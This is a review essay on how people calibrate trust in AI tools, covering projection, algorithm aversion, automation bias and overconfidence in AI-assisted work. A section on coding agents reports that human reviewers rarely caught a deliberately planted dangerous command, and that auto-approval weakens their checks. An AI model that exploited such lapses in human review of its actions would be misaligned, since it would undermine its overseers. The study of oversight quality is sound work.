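Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose a specific rule that people follow when they generalise. People judge an AI much as a teacher judges a pupil, by assuming that it has a single level of ability and that it finds the same tasks hard as people do. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection and write it as

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

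Someone with λ = 0 doesn't project at all, and someone with λ = 1 goes entirely by what people find hard.

They tested the idea with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests, measuring difficulty by the share of adults who got each problem wrong. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, got 82% of the problems right, and its error rate was about the same at every level of difficulty.

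The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance. On average, participants expected it to get 80% right, which was very close. But they expected about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. A user with these beliefs knows roughly how many errors to expect but looks for them in the wrong places, because she checks the hard answers and accepts the easy ones unchecked.

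Participants also saw ChatGPT's answer to one problem before revising their estimate for another. A success on a hard problem raised their estimates more than a success on an easy one, by about 13 percentage points according to the fitted slope. A failure on an easy problem lowered their estimates more than a failure on a hard one, but only by about 5 points. People predicting another person's performance showed the same pattern, which was reasonable in their case.

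Projection is a reasonable starting point, because someone who knows nothing about an AI system has to assume something. Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that AI performance is always unrelated to human difficulty. For long-term users, it matters more whether they drop the assumption when the evidence goes against it.

Dreyfuss and Raux had people delegate 60 problems, one at a time, to either an AI or a randomly chosen human. Half were grade-school problems, which humans solved 78% of the time and the AI 66%. The other half were high-school problems, which humans solved 23% of the time and the AI again 66%. After each problem, participants learned whether their choice had solved it. At the end, they chose who should do ten more problems of each type. The best choice was humans for the grade-school problems and the AI for the high-school ones.

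| Presentation of the AI | Best choice | AI for everything |
|---|---|---|
| "Morgan", with a human-like logo and animated typing | 55% | 34% |
| A "black box", with no human features | 73% | 15% |

Even after 60 rounds of immediate, accurate feedback, almost half of those who worked with Morgan made the wrong choice. Some of them were probably unlucky. A person who tried the AI and the humans on 15 easy problems each would see the AI do better about one time in six by chance. Such luck affects both groups equally, though, so it doesn't explain why the human-like version led more people to hand everything over.

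The groups were small, with 59 and 58 people. An earlier run with 309 people also found that fewer participants gave everything to the black box, but it did not find that more of them made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, and labelled the problems by school level in the second run.

Their mathematical model suggests why experience might fail to correct the error. Suppose a manager who projects completely uses AI only for hard tasks and sees it beat her staff. She concludes that it has more ability than they do and gives it the easy tasks as well. If it does worse than her staff on those, she concludes that it has less ability and stops using it. She then gets no evidence that could change her mind, and never settles on the sensible division of work.

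Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a library of staff-checked answers, so when it fails, it typically gives a good answer to a different question. The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges, three with useful answers and two with useless ones. One group's useless answers were misunderstandings a person might have, such as answering a question about car seat brands with advice on where to install the seat. The other group saw answers that other parents had rated just as useless but stranger, such as a reply about brands of baby food.

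Trust fell 75% more among parents who saw the strange answers. When offered a link to the chatbot, Dewey, or a link to parenting articles, 39% of them chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of them used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the other group, though these were only about 6 and 15 people.

It is less clear that these parents were wrong to react, since a chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food might misunderstand other questions too. But a strange answer does little direct harm, because any parent can see that it is useless. A bad answer that stays close to the topic is easier to mistake for a good one, yet parents lost less trust in the chatbot after seeing one.

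### Errors on easy tasks that made little difference

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) did not find that an AI tool loses more users when it fails at simple tasks than when it fails at hard ones. The researchers had expected this difference, which should appear if people assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the descriptions themselves, and earned 50 cents for each success.

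Average bids fell as the number of errors rose, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the tasks on which the errors occurred mattered much less, if at all. People bid 23 cents after errors on easy tasks and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This result may conflict less with Dreyfuss and Raux than it appears to, because Anthis and colleagues could have missed a small effect. In the mathematics experiment, a failure on an easy problem lowered beliefs by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. With 50 cents at stake, 5 points are worth 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues designed their experiment to detect differences of about 5 cents, and their result is compatible with a true difference of 2.5 cents.

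Bids also varied little, with a range of only 6 cents. Participants who took the ten examples at face value and cared only about their average winnings would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a range of 20 cents. The actual participants may have doubted their ability to describe a diagram, or disliked gambling.

The two results could follow from the same assumption. Suppose a user thinks a tool is either strong or weak. A weak tool succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and a strong tool on 94% and 50%. These numbers fit the Rasch model, a standard model in educational testing, because the strong tool's odds of success are four times the weak tool's on both kinds of task. The last column below divides the probability of each observation if the tool is strong by its probability if the tool is weak, so a lower number is stronger evidence that the tool is weak.

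| What the user sees | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easy task | 6% | 20% | 0.29 |
| Failure on a hard task | 50% | 80% | 0.63 |
| Failure on an easy task and success on a hard one | 3% | 4% | 0.74 |
| Success on an easy task and failure on a hard one | 47% | 64% | 0.74 |

Someone who sees a single failure, as in Dreyfuss and Raux's study, should take it more seriously if the task was easy. But the participants who watched the diagram tool fail on simple diagrams also watched it succeed on complex ones. Under the Rasch model, these two observations exactly cancel out, so only the total number of errors matters. This is close to what Anthis and colleagues found.

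So their result doesn't show that people have stopped projecting or that they have learned the tool's real pattern. A participant who had learned it would bid less on simple diagrams and more on complex ones, so her average bid could match that of someone who hadn't. The Rasch explanation doesn't fit perfectly either, because participants' stated expectations of AI did fall slightly more after errors on easy tasks than on hard ones.

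Another explanation, from Anthis and colleagues, is that people don't mind when an AI's pattern of errors differs from a human's, as long as they can see the pattern clearly. People trust a calculator, for example, even though it can't hold a conversation. The pattern was easy to spot in their experiment because the tasks ran roughly from easy to hard or from hard to easy, and a summary of the results followed. In an office, failures arrive weeks apart and in the middle of other work, which would make projection harder to overcome.

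Familiarity with AI may also matter. Five errors on easy tasks led to lower bids than five on hard ones, but only among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. This analysis was exploratory and the question was about following AI in the media, so the result is only a hint that people who know more about AI project less. It doesn't directly show whether the same is true of people who learned about AI by using it.

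### Carrying a belief from one task to another

People who use one general-purpose chatbot for grammar, travel plans and photographs may also generalise from its performance on one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work through ten items in each of three tasks, in varying order, with a simulated assistant. The assistant was right on 30% of grammar items, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. After every item, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next one right.

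Participants carried their beliefs about the assistant from one task to the next. Each additional 10 points of belief in it at the end of one task went with about 3 more points at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error because, in their view, a rational user would start afresh, but that seems too strict. When one product handles both tasks, skill at one is usually some evidence of skill at the other, and participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had set the assistant's accuracy separately for each task.

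The slow correction afterwards is harder to defend. Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, given their starting beliefs. Someone who comes to the grammar task with 90% confidence from the picture questions therefore starts too high and lowers her estimate too slowly. Meanwhile she will delegate too much, because people delegated more when they had more confidence in the assistant.

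This result also qualifies the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which people usually inferred nothing about an unrelated question from one answer. After seeing ten results from the same assistant, people apparently do form a general impression of it.

### Consultants outside the AI's abilities

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for small sums. The best-known experiment on professionals took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group, where 758 consultants did realistic work with or without GPT-4. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us* (2026) summarises the results, which appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026. One exercise, developing and marketing a new product, was within GPT-4's abilities. Consultants who used GPT-4 for it completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that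 graders rated about 32% higher.

The other exercise was a brand strategy case. GPT-4 handled the spreadsheet figures well but missed a crucial point in the interview notes, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion.

| Condition | Correct answers on the brand strategy case |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts | 60% |

Most of the consultants could solve the case unaided, so they had domain expertise. But both exercises looked to them like ordinary consulting work, so they could not tell from the tasks that GPT-4 would be good at one and bad at the other.

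The brief training did not help, but it is unclear whether it did harm. If the consultants were split evenly across the exercises and conditions, each percentage is based on about 126 people, and a 10.6-point gap between two groups of that size could be due to chance. People who are taught to write prompts may become more confident in the output without learning where the tool fails.

The experiment does not show why the consultants followed GPT-4. They may have generalised from earlier successes or tried to save effort on a hard case. The researchers also chose the case because GPT-4 would struggle with it, so the results do not show how often consultants run into such tasks at work. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model might well notice the point in the interview notes. If so, a consultant who avoids AI for brand strategy because of this experiment is also making an error.

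### When the model changes

Applying an impression of last year's model to its successor is also a generalisation, and results on the Remote Labor Index show how wrong it can be. The index tests AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the index, reported 2.5% for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

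Suppose a manager tried the best agent on ten such projects in October 2025. If each project was an independent trial, she had a 78% chance of seeing it fail every time, and she could fairly have concluded that agents were useless for this work. A year later, that conclusion is badly wrong, because Claude Fable 5.2 would fail all ten projects in only about one in 200 such ten-project tests.

Success rates also depend on the product. In Anthropic's results, two other current models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. If two managers tested different agents in the same month, one could therefore see twice the success rate of the other.

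Long experience with a tool can make an outdated impression of it harder to correct. Suppose a user's tool succeeded in 5 of 50 attempts last year, and the new version has succeeded in 6 of 10. If she counts all 60 attempts equally, she will put its success rate at 18%. A colleague who started this month and has seen only the 10 recent attempts will say 60%, which is rough but probably much closer. The experienced user shouldn't discard her old record entirely, because the new model may share some of the old one's weaknesses. But she should give it much less weight than its length suggests, and she would learn more from repeating a few of the tasks that used to fail than from all of last year's 50 attempts.

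Projection could turn this kind of pessimism into overconfidence. Dreyfuss and Raux extended their mathematical model to an AI that improves over time. In the model, people who project adopt the AI later than they should. Once it seems good enough, the same reasoning leads them to use it for everything, including tasks that people still do better.

People whose experience is with older tools can also miss new kinds of failure. Even at 41.3%, more than half of the freelance projects fall short of professional standard, possibly in new ways. Users of an agent that hardly ever finished a project had little chance to learn what goes wrong in finished ones. A manager who remembers files that wouldn't open may now receive a complete, well-formatted market analysis based on the wrong year's prices. Newer tools can also do things that older ones could not. A chatbot that only drafts emails can't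 send one to the wrong client, so a lawyer who has used it for three years without trouble has learned nothing about how often an agent with access to her mailbox will make that mistake.

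## Automation bias at different levels of AI experience

A lawyer who has had no trouble with her chatbot for three years may have stopped reading its drafts closely. It is unclear whether overreliance generally grows with experience, because research on older kinds of automation supports two opposite predictions.

### Complacency and avoidance

Aviation psychologists call it complacency when an operator monitors an automated system less than it needs. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency sets in when other work competes for the operator's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Steady reliability seems to make it worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when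 the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Watching an algorithm fail can have the opposite effect. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In one, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers. Some watched the model forecast how well 15 real students had done, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both, and the rest did neither. Those who made or watched forecasts saw the student's actual result after each one. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide their bonus, a dollar for each of ten forecasts within 5 percentiles of the truth.

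The model beat the humans in all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues. But people who had watched it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues explain that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver may stop trusting a satnav that picks a slow route, even though she would shrug off picking one herself. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people who have not yet seen an algorithm make errors often prefer its advice to a person's.

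Whether users become complacent about a tool or avoid it probably depends on how often they see its errors. Dietvorst's participants learned the true result every time, so they couldn't miss the model's errors. Someone monitoring a reliable system can go for long stretches without seeing one. After a year with the same AI tool, a user who checks every answer could therefore be put off using it, while one who checks none could become complacent. Outright avoidance may also be rarer at work than in these studies, where people had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. Dietvorst's later *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly, and most professionals can edit what a chatbot gives them.

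The damage an error does to trust also depends on how serious it was and how recently it happened. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images, each classified by a simulated AI. Participants acted either as military operators looking for security threats or as social media moderators protecting children. The classifier made at most one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The researchers varied how serious the mistake was and whether it came first, last or at a random point.

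Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a serious mistake came last. It was 3.35 when a minor mistake came last, although the classifier was equally accurate in both cases. One participant complained, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The objection is fair, since risk depends on how much harm an error does as well as how likely it is. The order of the images is a worse reason to change one's trust in the classifier, unless something suggests that the tool itself has changed.

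The evidence on timing is thin. The study had 16 groups of about 23 people each, and the significant differences between groups were all in the military setting. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no mistake, the extra loss of trust after a mistake that was both serious and late was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). They also asked participants how much they trusted the classifier instead of observing whether participants relied on it. If the result holds over longer periods, though, an experienced user's trust may depend more on how recently she saw a serious error than on how many errors she has seen.

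### A curve that rises and falls

Overreliance and underreliance on automation have both killed people in military settings. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the automated identification system on US Patriot missiles contributed to three deaths. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

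Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people with no AI background would be wary of AI advice, people with a little would follow it too readily, and people with a strong background would rely on it about as much as is warranted. In their view, those with a little background know enough to feel that they understand AI but not enough to see its limits, which is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect.

To test this, the researchers surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from a few visual features whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and gave an answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change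 their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training, and they chose at random whether its advice was right.

They compared how often people changed their answers after AI advice with their scores on three measures of AI background. The combined score weights knowledge at one-fifth and the other two measures at two-fifths each.

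| Measure of AI background | Changed answer at the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity: having heard or read about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge: two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience: programming, and using apps they recognised as AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined score | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All the curves have the shape that Horowitz and Kahn predicted. But the study gives much weaker support than the table suggests for the conclusion that a little experience with AI makes people trust it too readily and a lot of experience corrects this.

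None of the measures closely matches the hands-on familiarity a professional would have today. The one with the highest peak, which Horowitz and Kahn call familiarity, mostly reflects hearing about AI from the news or from friends. Their experience measure was based on whether people could program, whether they had used things like translation sites, film recommendations and search engines, and whether they thought these used AI. Someone who used a translation site every day without thinking of it as AI therefore scored lower than someone who knew it was. The survey took place in 2022, before most people had used a large language model. Nobody had any experience with the aircraft adviser itself, so the study measures how people with different backgrounds treat a new tool.

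The fall at the top of the curve is also less certain than the rise. The percentages are predictions from a regression that includes each score and its square. For the combined score x, which runs from 0 to 1, the formula is

change in log-odds of switching = 1.289x − 1.547x²

This formula peaks at x = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so the formula predicts more switching with more AI background for most of the sample. It gives 16% only when x is close to 1, and nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9 it gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background.

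The raw averages also fell among people with higher scores, so the decline is not just a product of the formula. These averages peaked earlier, near the average score of 0.22, then dropped and levelled off. Evidence about the highest scorers is limited, because only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly. One of those questions asked for the names of types of machine learning, which someone can know without knowing where AI tools fail.

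### Changing an answer is not always a mistake

Horowitz and Kahn's main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a drop from 25% to 16% could be an improvement or the reverse. Suppose someone does 100 rounds and gets 70 right at first. The advice is right half the time, so it contradicts a right answer in 35 rounds and a wrong answer in 15.

| | Changes to a right answer | Changes to a wrong answer | Total changes | Right in the end |
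|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone at the peak | 10 | 15 | 25 | 65 |
| Someone who has learned to spot bad advice | 10 | 6 | 16 | 74 |
| Someone who has stopped accepting good advice | 1 | 15 | 16 | 56 |

The last two people change their answers equally often, but one has become much better at using the advice and the other much worse.

It is also unclear how much switching would have been sensible. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 right, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an AI she believes has been extensively tested. The advice was right only about half the time, so it was worthless on average, but the description did not indicate this. Ignoring it happened to be a good policy in this experiment, but would lead to avoidable errors with a tool that is right 95% of the time.

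Horowitz and Kahn found some evidence that people with more AI background used the advice better. They looked at rounds in which AI advice led participants who had done badly during practice to change a wrong answer to a right one, or a right answer to a wrong one. The share of changes for the better rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This result is more useful than the main curve because it separates good changes from bad ones, but it covers only part of the sample.

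How often people changed their answers after AI advice varied almost as much with their skill at the task as with their AI background. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with their 236 West Point cadets, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier public survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public group. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of those rounds. Kahn and colleagues concluded that military education and exposure to AI can improve how people use it.

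The cadets probably had a second advantage that the equal rejection rates don't show, because those rates seem to include people who already agreed with the advice. The number of changes to a right answer would be more informative, and the published counts allow an estimate. Since the researchers randomised the advice, it should have been right in about half of the public's 1,592 rounds, or 796. The public kept their answers in 718 of those, which leaves about 78 changes to a right answer. The cadets kept theirs in 229 of about 258 such rounds, which leaves about 29.

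| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer | 143 | 20 |
| Changed to a right answer (estimate) | about 78 | about 29 |

On balance, the advice made the public's answers worse, but it did not harm the cadets' answers and may have improved them slightly. The cadet estimate could easily be off by ten, because the split between right and wrong advice would not have been exactly even, but the contrast between the groups is still striking. People whose first answers are usually right have more chances to switch to a wrong answer than to a right one, so the cadets must have been fairly good at telling which advice to take.

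It is much less clear that exposure to AI made the cadets good at rejecting wrong advice. In a regression on the rounds with wrong advice, cadets had about 61% lower odds of following it. AI background made no significant difference once the regression accounted for group. If the coefficients are standardised, as their standard errors suggest, a typical difference in AI background would lower the odds by only about 15%, even at the most favourable end of the 95% confidence interval. The two groups' average AI background scores differed by roughly that typical amount, so AI background as measured here could explain only a small part of the gap in following wrong advice.

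A regression with a straight-line term would miss an effect that first rises and then falls, but the curve itself doesn't clearly predict that the cadets would change their answers less than the public. Their average AI background score was 0.41, almost exactly at the peak of Horowitz and Kahn's formula. If AI background were what mattered, the formula would predict that the cadets changed their answers more than almost anyone. They did so in 14% of rounds with advice, compared with 23% for the public. The comparison is rough, because Kahn and colleagues weighted the parts of the score differently and added technical degrees to it. The raw averages peak earlier, which would put the cadets on the falling part of the curve, where Kahn and colleagues also place them.

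Skill at identifying aircraft is a more obvious explanation. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%. Someone who can identify the aircraft can tell when the advice is wrong, however little they know about AI. The practice score didn't predict errors in the regression either, which counts against this explanation. But five rounds are a crude test of skill, and a crude measure tends to make a real effect look smaller.

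The groups also differed in ways the regression could not separate. The cadets were all training as US army officers, while the public came from nine countries. The cadets took the survey three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common. They volunteered through a compulsory course in international relations, for a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited finished. The cadets may simply have taken a military identification task more seriously than the public did.

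One result suggests that the cadets had learned something useful about judging tools. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was still going on. For the public, the figures were practically the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Cadets were also more likely than the public to find AI exciting but less likely to think it more accurate than humans. Asking how well a system has been tested is a good habit, but people can learn it in a classroom, and West Point says it teaches cadets to use AI responsibly. The study gives little reason to think that the cadets got the habit from using AI themselves.

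### How experienced users supervise coding agents

Records of real use can show how supervision changes as people get used to a tool. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

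| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Automatic approval and interruptions both roughly doubled as users gained experience. This suggests that experience doesn't only make people complacent, since complacent users would interrupt less. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch for problems that need correcting. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users give the AI more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

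The rise in interruptions could even coincide with less intervention overall. A new user who is asked to approve each action can refuse a bad one, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Suppose that in 100 turns she refuses six actions and interrupts five times. A year later, she approves everything automatically and interrupts nine times in 100 turns. Her interruptions have almost doubled, but her total interventions have fallen from 11 to 9.

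Users also often interrupt for reasons other than catching errors. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone.

Experienced users may differ from new ones in ways other than experience. The analysis, published in February 2026, covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable are unlikely to have used it that much, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from sceptics leaving rather than users becoming more trusting. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that new users may check every step mainly because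 that is the default.

Less checking can be a reasonable response to a better tool. At Anthropic, staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. Software is also unusually easy to check because a programmer can run tests before releasing it, whereas a lawyer has no equivalent test for a contract that an agent drafted unsupervised.

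People who give an agent more room may also be better at dealing with its mistakes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to rate how well users seemed to understand their task in about 400,000 sessions. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, and one from an expert to about 12. When a session ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users still ended in success that could be verified from the record, compared with 4% of those with novices. The rating measures domain expertise rather than length of use. It is also partly circular, because Claude based it in part on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. Still, if experts have more long unsupervised runs, such runs are a poor measure of complacency.

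A better measure is how often people stop actions they should stop. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to act. That figure alone is weak evidence, because most requests are harmless. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9%. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

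This looks much like the complacency that aviation researchers described, and it took hours at most to develop. The figures may overstate the problem, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the quickest to click from the start. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do them badly.

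The same users are far more critical of the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them. They may have correctly concluded that their judgement matters more for the direction of the work than for routine commands. That would be a good use of their attention if the only risk were wasted work, but it does not protect against a rare destructive command in the middle of a sensible plan.

Someone who turns on automatic approval may therefore be giving up less protection than it seems. If she is no more careful than the testers, she would have had about a one in seven chance of stopping a dangerous command by approving each action by hand, and about one in 20 late in a long session. With automatic approval on, she can stop such a command only if she notices it while the agent is working and interrupts in time. Anthropic counted how often experienced users interrupt, but not how often they do so before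 something goes wrong.

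## AI knowledge and confidence in one's own AI-assisted work

Someone who gives an agent more freedom, or only skims a chatbot's draft, is relying on herself as well as on the tool. Trust in a tool, meaning a belief about how often its output is right, is different from trust in one's own results, which concerns the finished work after any checking and correcting. A user can judge the tool accurately and still misjudge her own results.

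If a user never spoils a right answer, the quality of her finished work is

share right in the end = a + (1 − a) × c

where a is the share of the tool's answers that are right and c is the share of its errors that she corrects. Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time, and she knows this. If she believes she corrects three errors in four, she will expect 95% of her finished answers to be right. If she actually corrects one in four, the figure is 85%, and she has three times as many errors as she thinks, although she is perfectly informed about the tool.

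### Law school problems with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge work they have done with AI. In their first experiment, 246 people in the United States worked through 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test using ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which they had to consult at least once per problem. They rated their confidence after each answer and estimated their total score at the end.

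The second experiment added a comparison group without AI and a small bonus for estimating their scores accurately, in case people in the first experiment had not bothered to think about theirs.

| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Second experiment, with ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
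| Second experiment, without AI (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

ChatGPT clearly improved people's scores, but it didn't make their estimates of those scores any more accurate, or clearly less accurate. In Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment, AI users seemed considerably more biased than an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had worked without AI, but the second experiment, which had its own comparison group, did not confirm this. People overrate themselves on these problems by about four points with or without AI, so the experiments are poor evidence that AI causes overconfidence. They are better evidence that when AI improves people's results, their estimates rise by about as much, so they stay as overconfident as before.

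Using ChatGPT on 20 problems didn't correct the error either. Before starting the first experiment, participants expected to get 15.96 right, and afterwards they thought they had got 16.50. They also thought ChatGPT would have got about 17 or 18 right by itself, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. Much of their overconfidence in their own scores may have been overconfidence in ChatGPT.

Participants' confidence in individual answers did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the first experiment, confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.62. In the second, the AUC was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it.

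AI changed who was overconfident. Without it, the weakest performers overrated themselves most, partly because they were worse at judging their own answers (the Dunning–Kruger effect). A statistical model showed no sign that, among people using ChatGPT, stronger performers were better judges of their own work. Most of their scores were close to 14, which was also close to ChatGPT's own score. If the tool does most of the reasoning, a good score is weak evidence that the person can recognise a bad answer.

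### Self-rated AI knowledge

In both experiments, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more. The correlations were 0.21 and 0.20, which Fernandes and colleagues call small. In the first experiment, someone one standard deviation above average in technical understanding would have overestimated her score by about 4.3 problems, and someone equally far below average by about 2.7. People who claimed more understanding expected higher scores, but technical understanding was practically unrelated to performance.

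The measure is SNAIL, a 31-item questionnaire in which people rate their own technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application of AI. Practical application is the closest of the three to hands-on familiarity, and it did not correlate significantly with overestimation in either experiment (0.05 and 0.09). But people who rated themselves highly on it were more confident in their individual answers. The experiments therefore give some reason to worry about people who believe they understand how AI works, but much less reason to think that practical experience makes people overrate their scores.

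Self-ratings are a weak measure of knowledge, because people who know little may not realise how much there is to know. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, pooled three correlations between self-rated and tested knowledge and got 0.055, not distinguishable from zero. All three came from one research programme, so the true figure could well be higher. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also describes self-reports and objective tests as misaligned.

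This leaves at least two other explanations for the result. People who rate themselves generously on a questionnaire will probably also overestimate their test scores, whatever they know about AI. Participants also filled in SNAIL after the problems, so someone who believed she had scored 18 out of 20 with ChatGPT had a reason to rate her AI skills highly. Feeling knowledgeable could also cause overconfidence directly, as Horowitz and Kahn suggested for people with a little AI background. Testing participants' actual knowledge of AI before the problems would help to separate these explanations.

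### One prompt per problem

Most participants rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Finnish computing institute HIIT. A minority must have prompted it more often, because participants in the first experiment sent 11,944 prompts, about 2.4 per problem. About three-quarters of the prompts were copies of the questions. When Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how they had used the chatbot, 59% described trusting it heavily and pasting in questions without assessing the answers.

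A single fluent answer gives users little to judge it by. If they ask again in a new chat and get a different answer, they know at least one is wrong. If they work out their own answer first, a disagreement shows them which problem to recheck. Users who only paste in questions and copy out the replies see neither sign, so after 20 problems they have learned almost nothing about which replies were wrong.

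According to HIIT, the researchers suggested that using several prompts per problem might therefore improve people's self-assessment. They did not test this, and more conversation may not help. In the study by Jones and colleagues, conversations with the assistant persuaded many people of wrong answers. In the first experiment with ChatGPT, the 31 people who described it as a partner in solving the problems scored 13.1 but thought they had scored 18.2, a larger gap than among those who pasted in the problems and trusted the answers. The group is small, but its results don't suggest that people judge their work better when they feel they are working with the AI.

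Participants' habit of prompting only once also limits how far the experiments' results apply to professionals. Few participants had taken the admission test before, and only a small payment depended on their answers. A lawyer working on a real case has more reason to challenge the AI's answers and more knowledge to draw on when doing so.

### Developers who thought they were faster

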